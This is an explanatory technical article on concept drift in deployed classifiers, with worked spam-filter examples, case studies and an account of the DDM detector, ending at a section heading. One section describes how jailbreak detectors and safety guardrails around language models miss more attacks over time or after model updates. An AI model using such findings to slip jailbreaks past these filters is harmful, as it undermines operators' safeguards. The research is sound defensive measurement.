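# Concept drift in deployed classifiers: detecting it and replacing the failing model

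## What concept drift is and why a good classifier starts to fail

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a predictive model works on. The damaging kind changes which answers are correct, so the model keeps giving answers that used to be right. The problem matters most for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as spam filters or software that flags suspicious card payments. To build a classifier, developers collect past inputs together with the correct answer for each, called its label, and a training algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels as often as possible. The classifier then applies that rule to inputs whose labels are not yet known.

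Before deploying a classifier, its builders test it on labelled examples held back from training. If it errs on 10% of them, they expect it to err on about 10% of inputs in service. This expectation relies on the training, test and service data all following the same distribution, meaning that each combination of input and label turns up with the same frequency in all three. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes this as the classical setup of machine learning. If the distribution changes after testing, the test error may no longer predict the error in service.

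Writing out the error rate shows what can go wrong. With x for the input and y for the label,

error rate = sum over all x of p(x) × P(y differs from the classifier's answer, given x)

Here p(x) is the share of inputs that look like x. Neither quantity on the right is part of the classifier, so the classifier's error rate can change even if its code and parameters don't.

### Real drift and virtual drift

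*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) both define drift using the joint distribution p(x, y). The concept at a given time is that distribution, and concept drift has occurred between times t and u if p_t(x, y) ≠ p_u(x, y). Since p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x), the change can be in p(x), p(y|x), or both.

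Real drift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Gama and colleagues give the example of someone who reads property news to find a flat. Articles on homes are relevant until the reader buys a flat and starts planning a holiday. Articles on holiday houses then become relevant instead, although the news portal publishes the same mixture as before.

Virtual drift is a change in p(x), the mix of inputs, while p(y|x) stays the same. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that now receives winter readings. The same readings still indicate the same weather, but the model now receives readings that were rare in its training data.

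The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Some authors reserve "concept drift" for real drift and call virtual drift "data drift". Webb and colleagues prefer "class drift" and "covariate drift", and Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings that earlier papers gave to "virtual drift". Real and virtual drift also often occur together.

### A spam filter, worked through

A spam filter might reduce each message to a score x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Messages above 0.5 are spam and the rest are legitimate, but 10% of the labels are flipped at random, for example because readers click the wrong button. A message is therefore labeled spam with probability 0.9 if its score is above 0.5, and 0.1 if it is below. Trained on enough of this mail, the filter sets its cut-off at 0.5. It is then wrong only on the flipped labels, which are 10% of messages, and no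 other rule can do better because x doesn't help predict which labels are flipped.

Now readers change their minds about some of the mail. Suppose the band from 0.5 to 0.75 holds shop newsletters, which people used to throw out and now want. The true cut-off has moved to 0.75 and the filter's is still at 0.5. On three quarters of the mail the two cut-offs agree, and the filter errs at the old rate of 10%. On the newsletters it is wrong unless chance has flipped the label, so it errs on 90%:

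0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

Spam that reaches the inbox stays at 5% of all mail, but legitimate mail in the junk folder rises from 5% to 25% of all mail and now makes up half of that folder.

An engineer who could inspect only the filter would not notice this change. The scores are still uniform between 0 and 1, and the filter still sends half the mail to junk, though only 30% of the mail is now spam. The filter has learned the 10% noise, so it assigns a probability of 0.9 to every verdict. It computes that probability from x alone, so its average confidence stays at 0.9 while the share of correct verdicts drops to 0.7.

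The same holds for any classifier. Whatever a monitor computes from the inputs is a function of x, and if p(x) does not change, the distribution of that function cannot change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and reports a test in which pure real drift did not change any of the label-free indicators at all. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, proves a matching result for confidence: when only p(y|x) changes, no way of pooling a fixed model's per-prediction scores detects the change better than chance. Both results concern pure real drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in many applications the inputs shift along with the right answers. Monitoring without labels depends on these cases, because the inputs can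 then hint at the drift.

If the true cut-off returns to 0.5 and only the mix of mail changes, the filter's error rate stays at 0.10. For example, if a spam campaign pushes 80% of messages above 0.5, the filter errs on 10% of the messages on each side of the cut-off, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.10. Any other mix gives the same rate because the chance of an error is 0.1 at every x. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a real dataset of 590,000 card transactions, which was screened for an experiment. The dataset showed a clear shift in 190 of its 428 input features, but the classifier's performance did not consistently get worse.

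Only a filter that is right everywhere has that immunity, and few filters are. Suppose hardly any training messages fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and the filter ended up with its cut-off at 0.6. Suppose also that it misclassifies 90% of the mail in that gap and 10% of the rest. If 1% of the mail lands in the gap, the error rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108, and nobody would notice a problem. If 30% of the mail later lands there, the error rate rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, though p(y|x) has not changed. This is why *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) warns that virtual drift can still cause trouble for a model in use.

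In all of these cases, the error rate is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the share of mail that the filter's cut-off and the true cut-off classify differently. Real drift raises q by moving the true cut-off, which creates a range of mail that the two classify differently. Virtual drift raises q by sending more mail into a range where they already differed. In *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts*, Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021) argue that strategies for real drift may suit virtual drift badly, since the true boundaries between classes have not moved. A team that discards its old data in response to virtual drift loses labels that are still correct.

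A higher error rate does not prove that retraining will help, either. If the cut-off stays at 0.5 but the share of flipped labels rises from 10% to 30%, perhaps because readers have become careless, the filter's error rate rises to 0.30, as it did with the newsletters. This is real drift by definition, since p(y|x) has changed, but the old filter is still the best one and a new one would make just as many mistakes. Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's losses and real drift vague and dependent on the model, and this is one of the ways in which that connection fails.

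### Sudden, slow and returning changes

Drifts also differ in how they unfold. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) give each drift a start point and an end point in the stream of examples. In abrupt drift, the two points are the same. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant where someone replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, so from one reading to the next, the same number corresponds to a different physical value.

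In gradual drift, the old and new concepts coexist for a while, and examples come more and more often from the new one. For example, the property reader becomes interested in holiday houses but keeps going back to flats for some weeks. In incremental drift, a single concept changes smoothly through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out.

The difference between gradual and incremental drift can matter when deciding whether to replace the spam filter, although some authors treat the two as the same thing. Halfway through a gradual change, half of the readers want the newsletters and half do not, and the old filter errs on 20% of messages. Halfway through an incremental change, the true cut-off has moved to 0.625, and the old filter also errs on 20%, so its error rate alone does not distinguish the two cases. Under incremental drift, a new filter with its cut-off at 0.625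 brings the error back to 10%. Under gradual drift, a newsletter is spam with probability 0.5, so no cut-off does better than 20%, and replacing the filter at that moment gains nothing.

In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns. Webb and colleagues give the example of a phone app that its owner uses one way at home and another way at work. They also count the seasons as recurring drift, whereas *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats a known cycle, such as hotter weather every summer, as part of the concept. Much of this disagreement can be resolved by looking at the model's inputs. Summer and winter can belong to one concept if the date is an input, but without it p(y|x) changes back and forth every year, and whoever maintains the model has to deal with that change whether or not it is called drift.

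### The error stream

Because real drift can leave the inputs unchanged, most detectors monitor the error stream, a sequence with a 0 for each correct prediction and a 1 for each wrong one, recorded once the true labels are known. As long as the model and the concept stay fixed and the messages are independent, the error stream behaves like tosses of a biased coin. In the running example, the probability of a 1 is 0.10 before the drift and 0.30 after it. Detecting the drift means deciding from the error stream alone that this probability has changed.

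Evaluators usually produce an error stream by test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2012) traces the term "prequential" to a 1984 paper by Dawid. The model predicts each example's label when the example arrives. Once the true label comes in, the evaluator records 0 for a correct prediction or 1 for an error, and only then may the model train on the example. Every example tests the model before the model trains on it, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate test set. Cross-validation, the standard procedure for fixed datasets, is unsuitable for streams because it mixes up the order of the examples and so tests models on data older than their training data.

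A classifier's running average error rate is a poor signal of drift because it gives old errors as much weight as new ones. Suppose the spam filter has handled 10,000 messages at an error rate of 10% and then 1,000 at 30%. The average over all of them is 1,300 / 11,000, or 11.8%, only slightly above the original 10%, while the average over the last 1,000 is 30%. For this reason, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues recommend forgetting old errors, either with a sliding window that keeps only recent ones or with a fading factor, a number just below 1 (such as 0.999) that shrinks the weight of every old error at each step. Forgetting also gives a fairer measure of a model that improves as it trains, because the running average still counts its early mistakes and makes it look worse than it has become.

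Test-then-train evaluation allows training after each example but does not require it. Many deployed models are frozen, meaning their parameters don't change until someone installs a new version. Others keep learning, adjusting a little after each label. Dasari simulated both kinds with the same simple linear classifier on one synthetic stream and two built from real records, with the drift starting halfway through. Without any full retraining, the frozen model's accuracy after the drift was 50.5% on the synthetic data, 28.7% on network traffic records and 48.9% on loan records, compared with 77.4%, 96.0% and 71.5% for the model that kept learning.

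Continued learning does not suit every model. Dasari's result comes from a linear model that received labels immediately, but many deployed models are nonlinear or receive labels late. Gama and colleagues add that models that keep learning adapt slowly to abrupt change, because new examples only dilute the old ones. Continued learning also makes drift harder to detect, because the model's errors jump at the drift and then subside as it adapts, sometimes before a detector has enough evidence to react.

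### Updating on a schedule or on an alarm

Someone has to decide when to train a successor to a frozen model. The simplest policy is to retrain on a schedule, such as every night or every 10,000 messages, whether or not the concept has changed. Gama and colleagues call this blind adaptation. In what they call informed adaptation, a drift detector monitors the error stream or some other measurement and raises an alarm when the concept appears to have changed.

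In the spam filter example, the newsletters cause 0.2 extra errors per message. If the filter is retrained every 10,000 messages, a drift that starts at a random moment lasts 5,000 messages on average and causes 1,000 extra errors. A detector that raises its alarm after 500 messages limits the extra errors to 100. When there is no drift, it triggers no retraining unless it raises a false alarm, but it can also miss a drift altogether. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) aim to minimise the total cost of retraining and errors. They found that drift detectors are poor triggers when retraining is expensive, because they trigger it far too often.

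Dasari's simulations compare the policies directly. Each policy could retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times over 10,000 synthetic examples. One spread its retrains evenly, one retrained when the recent error rate crossed a fixed threshold, and one followed ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer stretches of the error stream. The frozen model's accuracy after the drift began was as follows.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
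|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule won clearly on abrupt and gradual drift. On recurring drift the alarms came out ahead, but by a margin that chance could explain. These results are strong evidence against assuming that detection must be worthwhile, though they are partly due to badly set alarms. The error-threshold policy fired when the error rate over the last 200 examples passed 27%, and the normal rate was already 23.8%. Over 200 examples, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 3 points either way, so the alarm was bound to go off on noise. In the frozen-model runs, the policy used 66–77% of its allowance before the drift had begun. ADWIN had the opposite problem and left most of its allowance unused when the drift was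 gradual. The schedule always had a retrain coming within 2,000 examples, which works well if drift is certain to come but much less well if it comes once in a million messages.

Teams that rely on alarms work in a cycle. The model in service labels each input, and the detector updates its statistic on the error stream as the true labels arrive, which in some applications happens late or never. Many detectors, beginning with the Drift Detection Method (DDM), have a lower warning level at which the system starts to prepare a new model while the old one stays in service. If the statistic then crosses the drift level, the system declares drift, trains the new model on recent examples if it has not already done so, replaces the old model and resets the detector to watch the new error stream. In the slowest of Dasari's main settings, a new model was not ready until more than 520 examples after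 the trigger. During a wait that long, the spam filter would make about 156 mistakes, while an up-to-date one would make 52.

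## Recorded cases of classifiers that degraded in use

In the spam filter example, the cause of the extra errors is given. People who run real classifiers first see alerts multiply or malware slip through, and then have to find out why. Published cases usually measure the drop in performance well, but its cause much less well.

### Faults that resemble drift

If the spam filter's error rate climbs from 10% to 30%, the newsletters are only one possible reason.

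The data feed may have broken. If a software update leaves the score blank on a random half of messages and the filter reads a blank as 0, it delivers all of those messages to the inbox. Half of them are spam, so it errs on 50% of them. It still errs on 10% of the rest, so the overall error rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

The filter may never have suited its current users. If the company installs it for a second group of customers who have always wanted the newsletters, it misclassifies 30% of their mail from the first day.

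The labelling may also have changed. If the staff who label messages receive new instructions to mark newsletters as legitimate, but readers still delete them, the recorded error rate rises to 30% even though the filter is as accurate as before.

Retraining is the right response to the newsletter drift, but if a broken feed has left scores blank, retraining on them would build the fault into the filter. An engineer can test for a broken feed by running stored raw messages through the current software. If the scores differ from the old ones, the software has changed. Results from a customer group's first day show whether the filter ever worked for that group. Real drift and a new labelling practice can produce identical records, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the date of the new labelling instructions or a survey of readers.

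### Hospital risk scores and the pandemic

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after its nurses complained that there were too many.

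Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the record supports only the claim that it produced more alerts than the nurses could use. The case is nevertheless often described as a model failing in the pandemic, and *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes the pandemic as disrupting the model's performance. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts need a further explanation, and some or all of them may have been correct, given how ill many COVID-19 patients were.

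The US Veterans Health Administration has records of outcomes as well as scores for its Care Assessment Needs algorithm, which estimates the risk that a veteran will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Several of its offices treat the top tenth of scores as high risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined five years of data on more than 5 million veterans a year. Of the veterans in the top tenth in December 2016, 18.3% were admitted or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those in the top tenth in December 2020. Kolla and colleagues put the increase in people wrongly marked as high risk at 18,288. The algorithm's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, stayed stable.

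Almost all of the fall occurred because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. The algorithm always marks a tenth of people as high risk, and that tenth contained about 48% of the cases in both years. Because there were a fifth fewer cases overall, there were also about a fifth fewer in the high-risk group.

The reason the outcome became rarer is less clear. The algorithm's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, so judging by its inputs, the veterans were about as ill as before. This suggests real drift, in which people with the same records had become less likely to be admitted or die, though Kolla and colleagues did not measure this directly. Shifts in the inputs are a weaker explanation. Nineteen inputs had changed markedly, including office visits and telehealth use, but when Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the suspect inputs, performance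 fell just as much.

Kolla and colleagues link the change to the pandemic, but the timing does not fully fit. About two thirds of the drop had already appeared in the scores from December 2019, and the 90-day window for those scores closed in March 2020, just as the pandemic was reaching American hospitals.

Some pandemic effects faded without any repair. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, which concerns models that predict death around the time of surgery, describes an abrupt change in the mix of patients that had largely receded after the second wave. Anaesthetists had also begun to record the ASA score, a standard grade of a patient's health before surgery, more often, and that change lasted. It would shift the inputs of a model that uses the score even if the patients were no different.

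### Malware and opponents who adapt

Malware authors, unlike patients, have a reason to adapt to the classifier. According to research summarised in *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions of their code to public scanning services and revise it until no scanner flags it.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compiled the longest record, *LAMDA*, which covers about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later ones. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, missed under 2% of the malware from the training years, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 onwards. Its false alarms did not increase.

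*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers degrade less with other kinds of input, such as records of what an app does when it runs or a graph of the calls between its functions. The table gives LightGBM's F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malware.

| Inputs | Training period | Near future | Far future |
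|---|---|---|---|
| Code and permissions (Haque and colleagues) | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| Code and permissions (Kamol and colleagues) | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Behaviour when run | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Function-call graph | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| Best combination | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

Performance declined over time with every kind of input. Combining different kinds helped in the far future, though Kamol and colleagues report the best of several combinations for each period, which makes the result look better than it is.

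These results are convincing evidence of a decline, but less convincing about its size, because F1 depends on how common malware is in the test data. A classifier that misses half of all malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps has an F1 of 66 if half the apps are malware, and 53 if only 5% are. The two sharpest drops that Haque and colleagues report came in 2017 and 2024, both years for which they could find little malware. Miss rates do not depend on how common malware is, but they varied widely from year to year. F1 also rose again between 2019 and 2022, which would not happen if the classifiers had aged steadily.

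The way researchers build a dataset also affects how well a detector scores. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran five detectors on two respected Android datasets covering the same years, and all five scored higher on one than on the other. One dataset counted an app as malware if 15 antivirus engines flagged it, the other if 4 did. The datasets also differed in how apps were dated and which markets they came from. When Chow and colleagues repeated the sampling for one dataset with the same settings, a 2025 copy of the source archive gave a different mix of malware families from a 2019 copy, because old malware keeps reappearing. In their survey, 95% of Android malware datasets broke at least three of their recommendations. A decline measured on any one of these datasets may therefore reflect both drift and changes in how its builders dated and labelled the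 apps.

Not all of the real change comes from opponents. *Fast & Furious* (2022) names periodic trends and the evolution of the Android platform as the main reasons malware changed in an older collection. *DRMD* (2025) adds that harmless apps also change when developers add features. Classifiers perform worse when tested on data from later years, which is consistent with adaptive opponents but does not establish them as the cause.

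Evidence from Windows malware is tighter and shows a much milder decline. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports on a classifier trained on three months of data and tested on each later month of a 14-month collection. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986. Over the same period, the share of each month's malware from families absent from training grew from 1.3% to as much as 18%. The classifier caught 97–99% of malware from known families but only 70–96% from new ones in the same months, so novelty explains the misses better than the passage of time does. The threshold meant to give 0.1% false alarms gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

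Malware can cause either kind of drift. A new program that resembles nothing in the training data causes virtual drift. One that imitates harmless apps so closely that the classifier receives the same inputs for both causes real drift, because those inputs now come from malware more often than before. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) notes that security researchers usually call both "concept drift", so a paper on malware drift may be about either.

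*Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of older Android malware detectors fell from about 92% in 2017 to about 60% in 2021. A system of AI agents that ran each app and judged its behaviour, without training on labelled samples, stayed between 87% and 92% accurate. Malware could therefore still be distinguished from harmless apps, but the old detectors had apparently learned signs that went out of date. The comparison may favour the agents, since their underlying models could have learned about these malware families from published descriptions.

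### Ordinary ageing

Many classifiers degrade even without a pandemic or an adversary. Vela and colleagues examined 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which cites this result, warns against reading the 91% as the share of deployed tools that will degrade.

A classifier's decline can be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied an intensive-care sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it did originally.

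Network traffic changes faster. Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, trained a classifier on a week of encrypted internet traffic to identify the service each connection belonged to, using features such as the sizes and directions of the first packets. They tested it on the rest of the year. Without retraining, its average F1 was 55. A copy that they retrained whenever a test on the data signalled a change, 33 times in all, averaged 86.

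Much of the gap opened in March, when performance collapsed for most services and the frozen classifier did not recover. Soukup and colleagues attribute the collapse to a change in the equipment that monitors the network. If so, the data feed changed, but the traffic may not have. Retraining still worked because the new monitoring stayed in place.

Smaller drifts followed every few months, mainly in the sizes of the first and fourth packets. This fits the proposed cause, because services send their security certificates in the first packets of a connection and renew them regularly. The match is better evidence than a date alone, though Soukup and colleagues did not test the cause by experiment. The inputs also shifted every weekend, sometimes almost enough to trigger retraining, with little effect on performance.

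Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, leaving out any system that had been retrained or adjusted. AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.07. In the two acute-care systems, the predicted risks stopped matching the actual ones while AUROC was still close to its original value. The mismatch grew as more inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, arrived late or not at all. It had almost no association with changes in patient demographics.

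This looks like a data feed problem, but Kopanitsa presents it only as an association. Busier wards, for example, could both delay the records and change which patients deteriorate.

### Filters around language models

Operators of language models often use a classifier to screen what users send. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. They trained it on the first month of a ten-month collection from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the period, while a detector retrained every week caught 99.7%.

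The speed of this decline depends partly on how Piet and colleagues built the collection. About three quarters of the attacks have simulated dates. For each day, they drew these attacks from a public website according to how many votes each had or was gaining. The selection reflects what was popular on that site, which may differ from what any provider received. They also assume that the correct label for a given request never changes, so the drift they study is virtual by definition. Their detector did far worse on two kinds of attack that were absent from the collection, so a sudden change in attack methods could hurt it much more than the gradual one they measured.

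A classifier can do poorly on new material without having degraded. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety filters. One was right on 85.3% of the full test set but on only 33.8% of the novel prompts, which did not come from public datasets. The paper suggests that this filter had overfitted to public test material or had even been trained on it. An operator who relied on the first figure would see errors climb soon after launch and could easily mistake that for drift.

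The firmest evidence of what causes a classifier to degrade comes from an experiment in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026). It tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version and ran the same prompts again. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

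Because the prompts and their labels stayed the same, the model update must have caused the change. AUROC moved by less than 0.006 in all 18 tests, so an operator who monitored only AUROC would have seen no problem. In all nine first-phase tests, Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to 1% by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, without retraining the probe.

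## Detecting drift from the error rate: the Drift Detection Method (DDM)

In most of these cases, people measured the decline afterwards by comparing results from different periods. A drift detector makes that comparison while the classifier is in use. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). *Implicit Concept Drift Detection for Multi-label Data Streams* (2022) lists it among the most frequently used detectors, and several later detectors are modifications of it.

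DDM uses only the error stream, so it works with any classifier. According to learning theory, a learning algorithm's error rate should fall as it trains on more examples, as long as their distribution stays the same. A significant rise therefore suggests that the concept has changed. The same reasoning applies to a frozen classifier, whose error rate should stay level under a stable distribution.

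For each new labelled example, numbered i since the detector last started, DDM does the following:

1. Update the running error rate p_i, which is the number of errors so far divided by i.
2. Compute its standard deviation, s_i = sqrt(p_i × (1 − p_i) / i). This is the typical distance between the measured error rate and the true one, and it shrinks as i grows.
3. If p_i + s_i is lower than at any earlier example, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
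4. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min, the detector has reached the warning level. Store this example and the ones that follow.
5. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min, the detector has reached the drift level. Train a new model on the examples stored since the warning, put it in place of the old one, and restart the detector from i = 1.

If p_i + s_i falls back below the warning level before it reaches the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model. The warning level determines where the new training data starts. Ideally, p_i + s_i reaches it just after the concept changes, so that almost all the stored examples belong to the new concept.

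### How long the alarm takes

Suppose DDM has monitored the spam filter for 1,000 messages when the readers change their minds about the newsletters. With 100 errors so far, p_min is 0.10 and s_min is 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the drift level at 0.128. From then on the filter makes 0.3 errors per message on average. If the errors arrive at exactly this rate, p + s reaches the warning level 49 messages after the drift and the drift level after 104. By then the filter has made about 21 more errors than it would have without the drift, and the new filter has the roughly 55 messages since the warning to train on.

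The delay depends heavily on how long the filter had been working well.

| Stable messages before the drift | Warning after | Alarm after | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 43 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 104 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 308 | 62 |
| 100,000 | 476 | 957 | 191 |

A short derivation explains the pattern. Let T be the number of stable examples, p the error rate during them, and d the rise in the error rate at the drift. After n further examples, the running error rate has risen by d × n / (T + n), which is close to d × n / T while n is much smaller than T. Over so few examples s_i hardly changes, so it stays close to s_min. The drift level is three times s_min above p_min, and s_i on the left side of the test already supplies one of the three. The running error rate only has to rise by the other two:

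d × n / T ≈ 2 × sqrt(p(1 − p) / T)

Solving for n gives

delay ≈ 2 × sqrt(p(1 − p)) × sqrt(T) / d

For the spam filter, sqrt(p(1 − p)) is 0.3 and d is 0.2, so the delay is about 3 × sqrt(T). That is 95 messages for T = 1,000 and 300 for T = 10,000, close to the figures in the table. The warning comes after about half as many messages.

A larger T makes the estimate of the old error rate more precise, so the rise that DDM requires shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(T). But each new error also moves the running average less, in proportion to 1/T. The second effect is stronger, so a hundred times as many stable messages make the delay about ten times as long. The longer delay is undesirable because a filter that has worked for a year is no less urgent to repair than one that has worked for a week.

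A long record does help with small drifts. Suppose the error rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.12. After 1,000 stable messages, the drift level is 0.128. The running error rate stays below 0.12 on average, so DDM would not be expected to raise the alarm. After 10,000 stable messages, the drift level is 0.109 and DDM raises the alarm, but only after about 4,800 more messages. The short formula underestimates this delay at 3,000 messages because it assumes that n is small compared with T.

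Real error streams are random, so single runs scatter around these figures. *Concept Drift Detection with DDM*, a GitHub discussion, describes a simulated stream with 100 examples at an error rate of about 10%, followed by 100 at about 30%. DDM raised its alarm at step 115, about 15 examples after the change, compared with 43 in the calculation on averages.

A model that is still learning delays detection further. If a model errs on 40% of its first 100 examples and 10% of the next 900, its running error rate is 13%, although its current rate is 10%. If drift then raised the current rate to 12%, the running rate would keep falling.

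### What the 95% and 99% levels mean

Gama and colleagues describe the warning level as a confidence level of 95% and the drift level as one of 99%. These figures come from the normal distribution, which error counts approximate in samples of more than about 30. A normally distributed quantity lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, and within three about 99.7% of the time. The 99% figure does not imply that 1% of DDM's alarms are false, or that 1% of stable streams trigger an alarm.

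Because the test adds s_i to the running error rate before comparing it with the threshold, the error rate needs to exceed p_min by only about two standard deviations for an alarm and one for a warning, rather than the nominal three and two. If p_min were the true error rate, a single check soon after the minimum would cross the drift level by chance about 2% of the time and the warning level about 16% of the time.

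p_min also tends to be lower than the true error rate, because DDM records it when p + s is lowest, which is usually when the filter has been lucky. Suppose the spam filter makes only 75 errors in its first 1,000 messages. DDM then sets the drift level just under the filter's true error rate of 0.10. As more messages arrive, the running error rate climbs back towards 0.10, and if later errors come at the average rate, DDM raises a false alarm around message 7,000. Fewer than one stream in 200 has so few errors by message 1,000, but DDM takes its minimum over every message, so luck at other points can also set the level too low.

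DDM also repeats the test at every example. Running 10,000 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would produce about 100 false alarms. DDM's actual count is much lower because its tests are far from independent: the running error rate after 5,001 examples is almost the same as after 5,000. How much lower depends on the filter's true error rate and the length of the stream. The risk of a false alarm is highest soon after DDM starts or restarts, when each example changes the running rate most, so an average over the whole stream would understate the early risk and overstate the later risk.

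Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, complain that most detectors give no way to control the rate of false alarms. In their example, a detector raises five alarms in a stream of 500 examples. If its average run length (the mean number of examples between false alarms) is 100, all five may well be false, but if it is 5,000, most are probably genuine. An operator can adjust DDM's sensitivity through its two multipliers, but cannot tell from them what the average run length will be.

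### A perfect start causes a false alarm

DDM can also signal drift too soon when a classifier is very accurate. Suppose a filter errs on 5% of messages. The chance that it makes no error on its first 30 messages is 0.95^30, or 0.21. If that happens, p_30 and s_30 are both zero, so DDM stores zero for p_min and s_min, and the warning and drift levels are also zero. No later value of p + s can be lower, so the levels stay at zero, and the first error puts p + s above both of them.

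Software handles an error-free start differently depending on whether it tests for "greater than" or "greater than or equal to". The 2004 rule uses "greater than or equal to", so a program that follows it literally raises an alarm at the first test if no error has occurred. The Python library Menelaus does this. With its default settings, it signals drift after 30 correct predictions in a row from a start, so a classifier that never errs would set off an alarm every 30 examples. Menelaus also recommends which examples to retrain on, and in this case it would recommend only one. Its documentation advises caution about one-example ranges because they indicate an abrupt change, but this one would result from an error-free start.

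*DDM (Drift Detection Method)*, the code in the R package datadriftR, uses a strict "greater than" comparison. It raises no alarm during the errorless stretch, then raises one at the first error, which at an error rate of 5% comes on average 20 messages later. Neither library has a safeguard for a stored minimum of zero.

Both begin testing at about the 30th example. According to the documentation for scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, which the R code follows, this minimum prevents false detections early on, when a single example carries a lot of weight. Thirty is enough for a classifier that errs on 20% of examples, since its chance of making no errors in the first 30 is about 0.1%. For one that errs on 1%, the chance is 74%. With a minimum of 129 examples, the chance of making no errors before testing begins is 0.1% at an error rate of 5%, but still 27% at 1%.

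A near-perfect start can also be a problem. If the filter makes one error in the first 90 messages, the drift level is 0.044. This is below the filter's true error rate of 0.05, so DDM will eventually raise a false alarm. Waiting for a certain number of errors, such as ten, would be safer than waiting for a certain number of examples.

This fault is easy to miss in experiments that start with an untrained model, because such a model nearly always makes mistakes on its first 30 examples. It matters most for a frozen classifier that was accurate when monitoring began, and for an accurate replacement after the detector has restarted.

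### The original experiments

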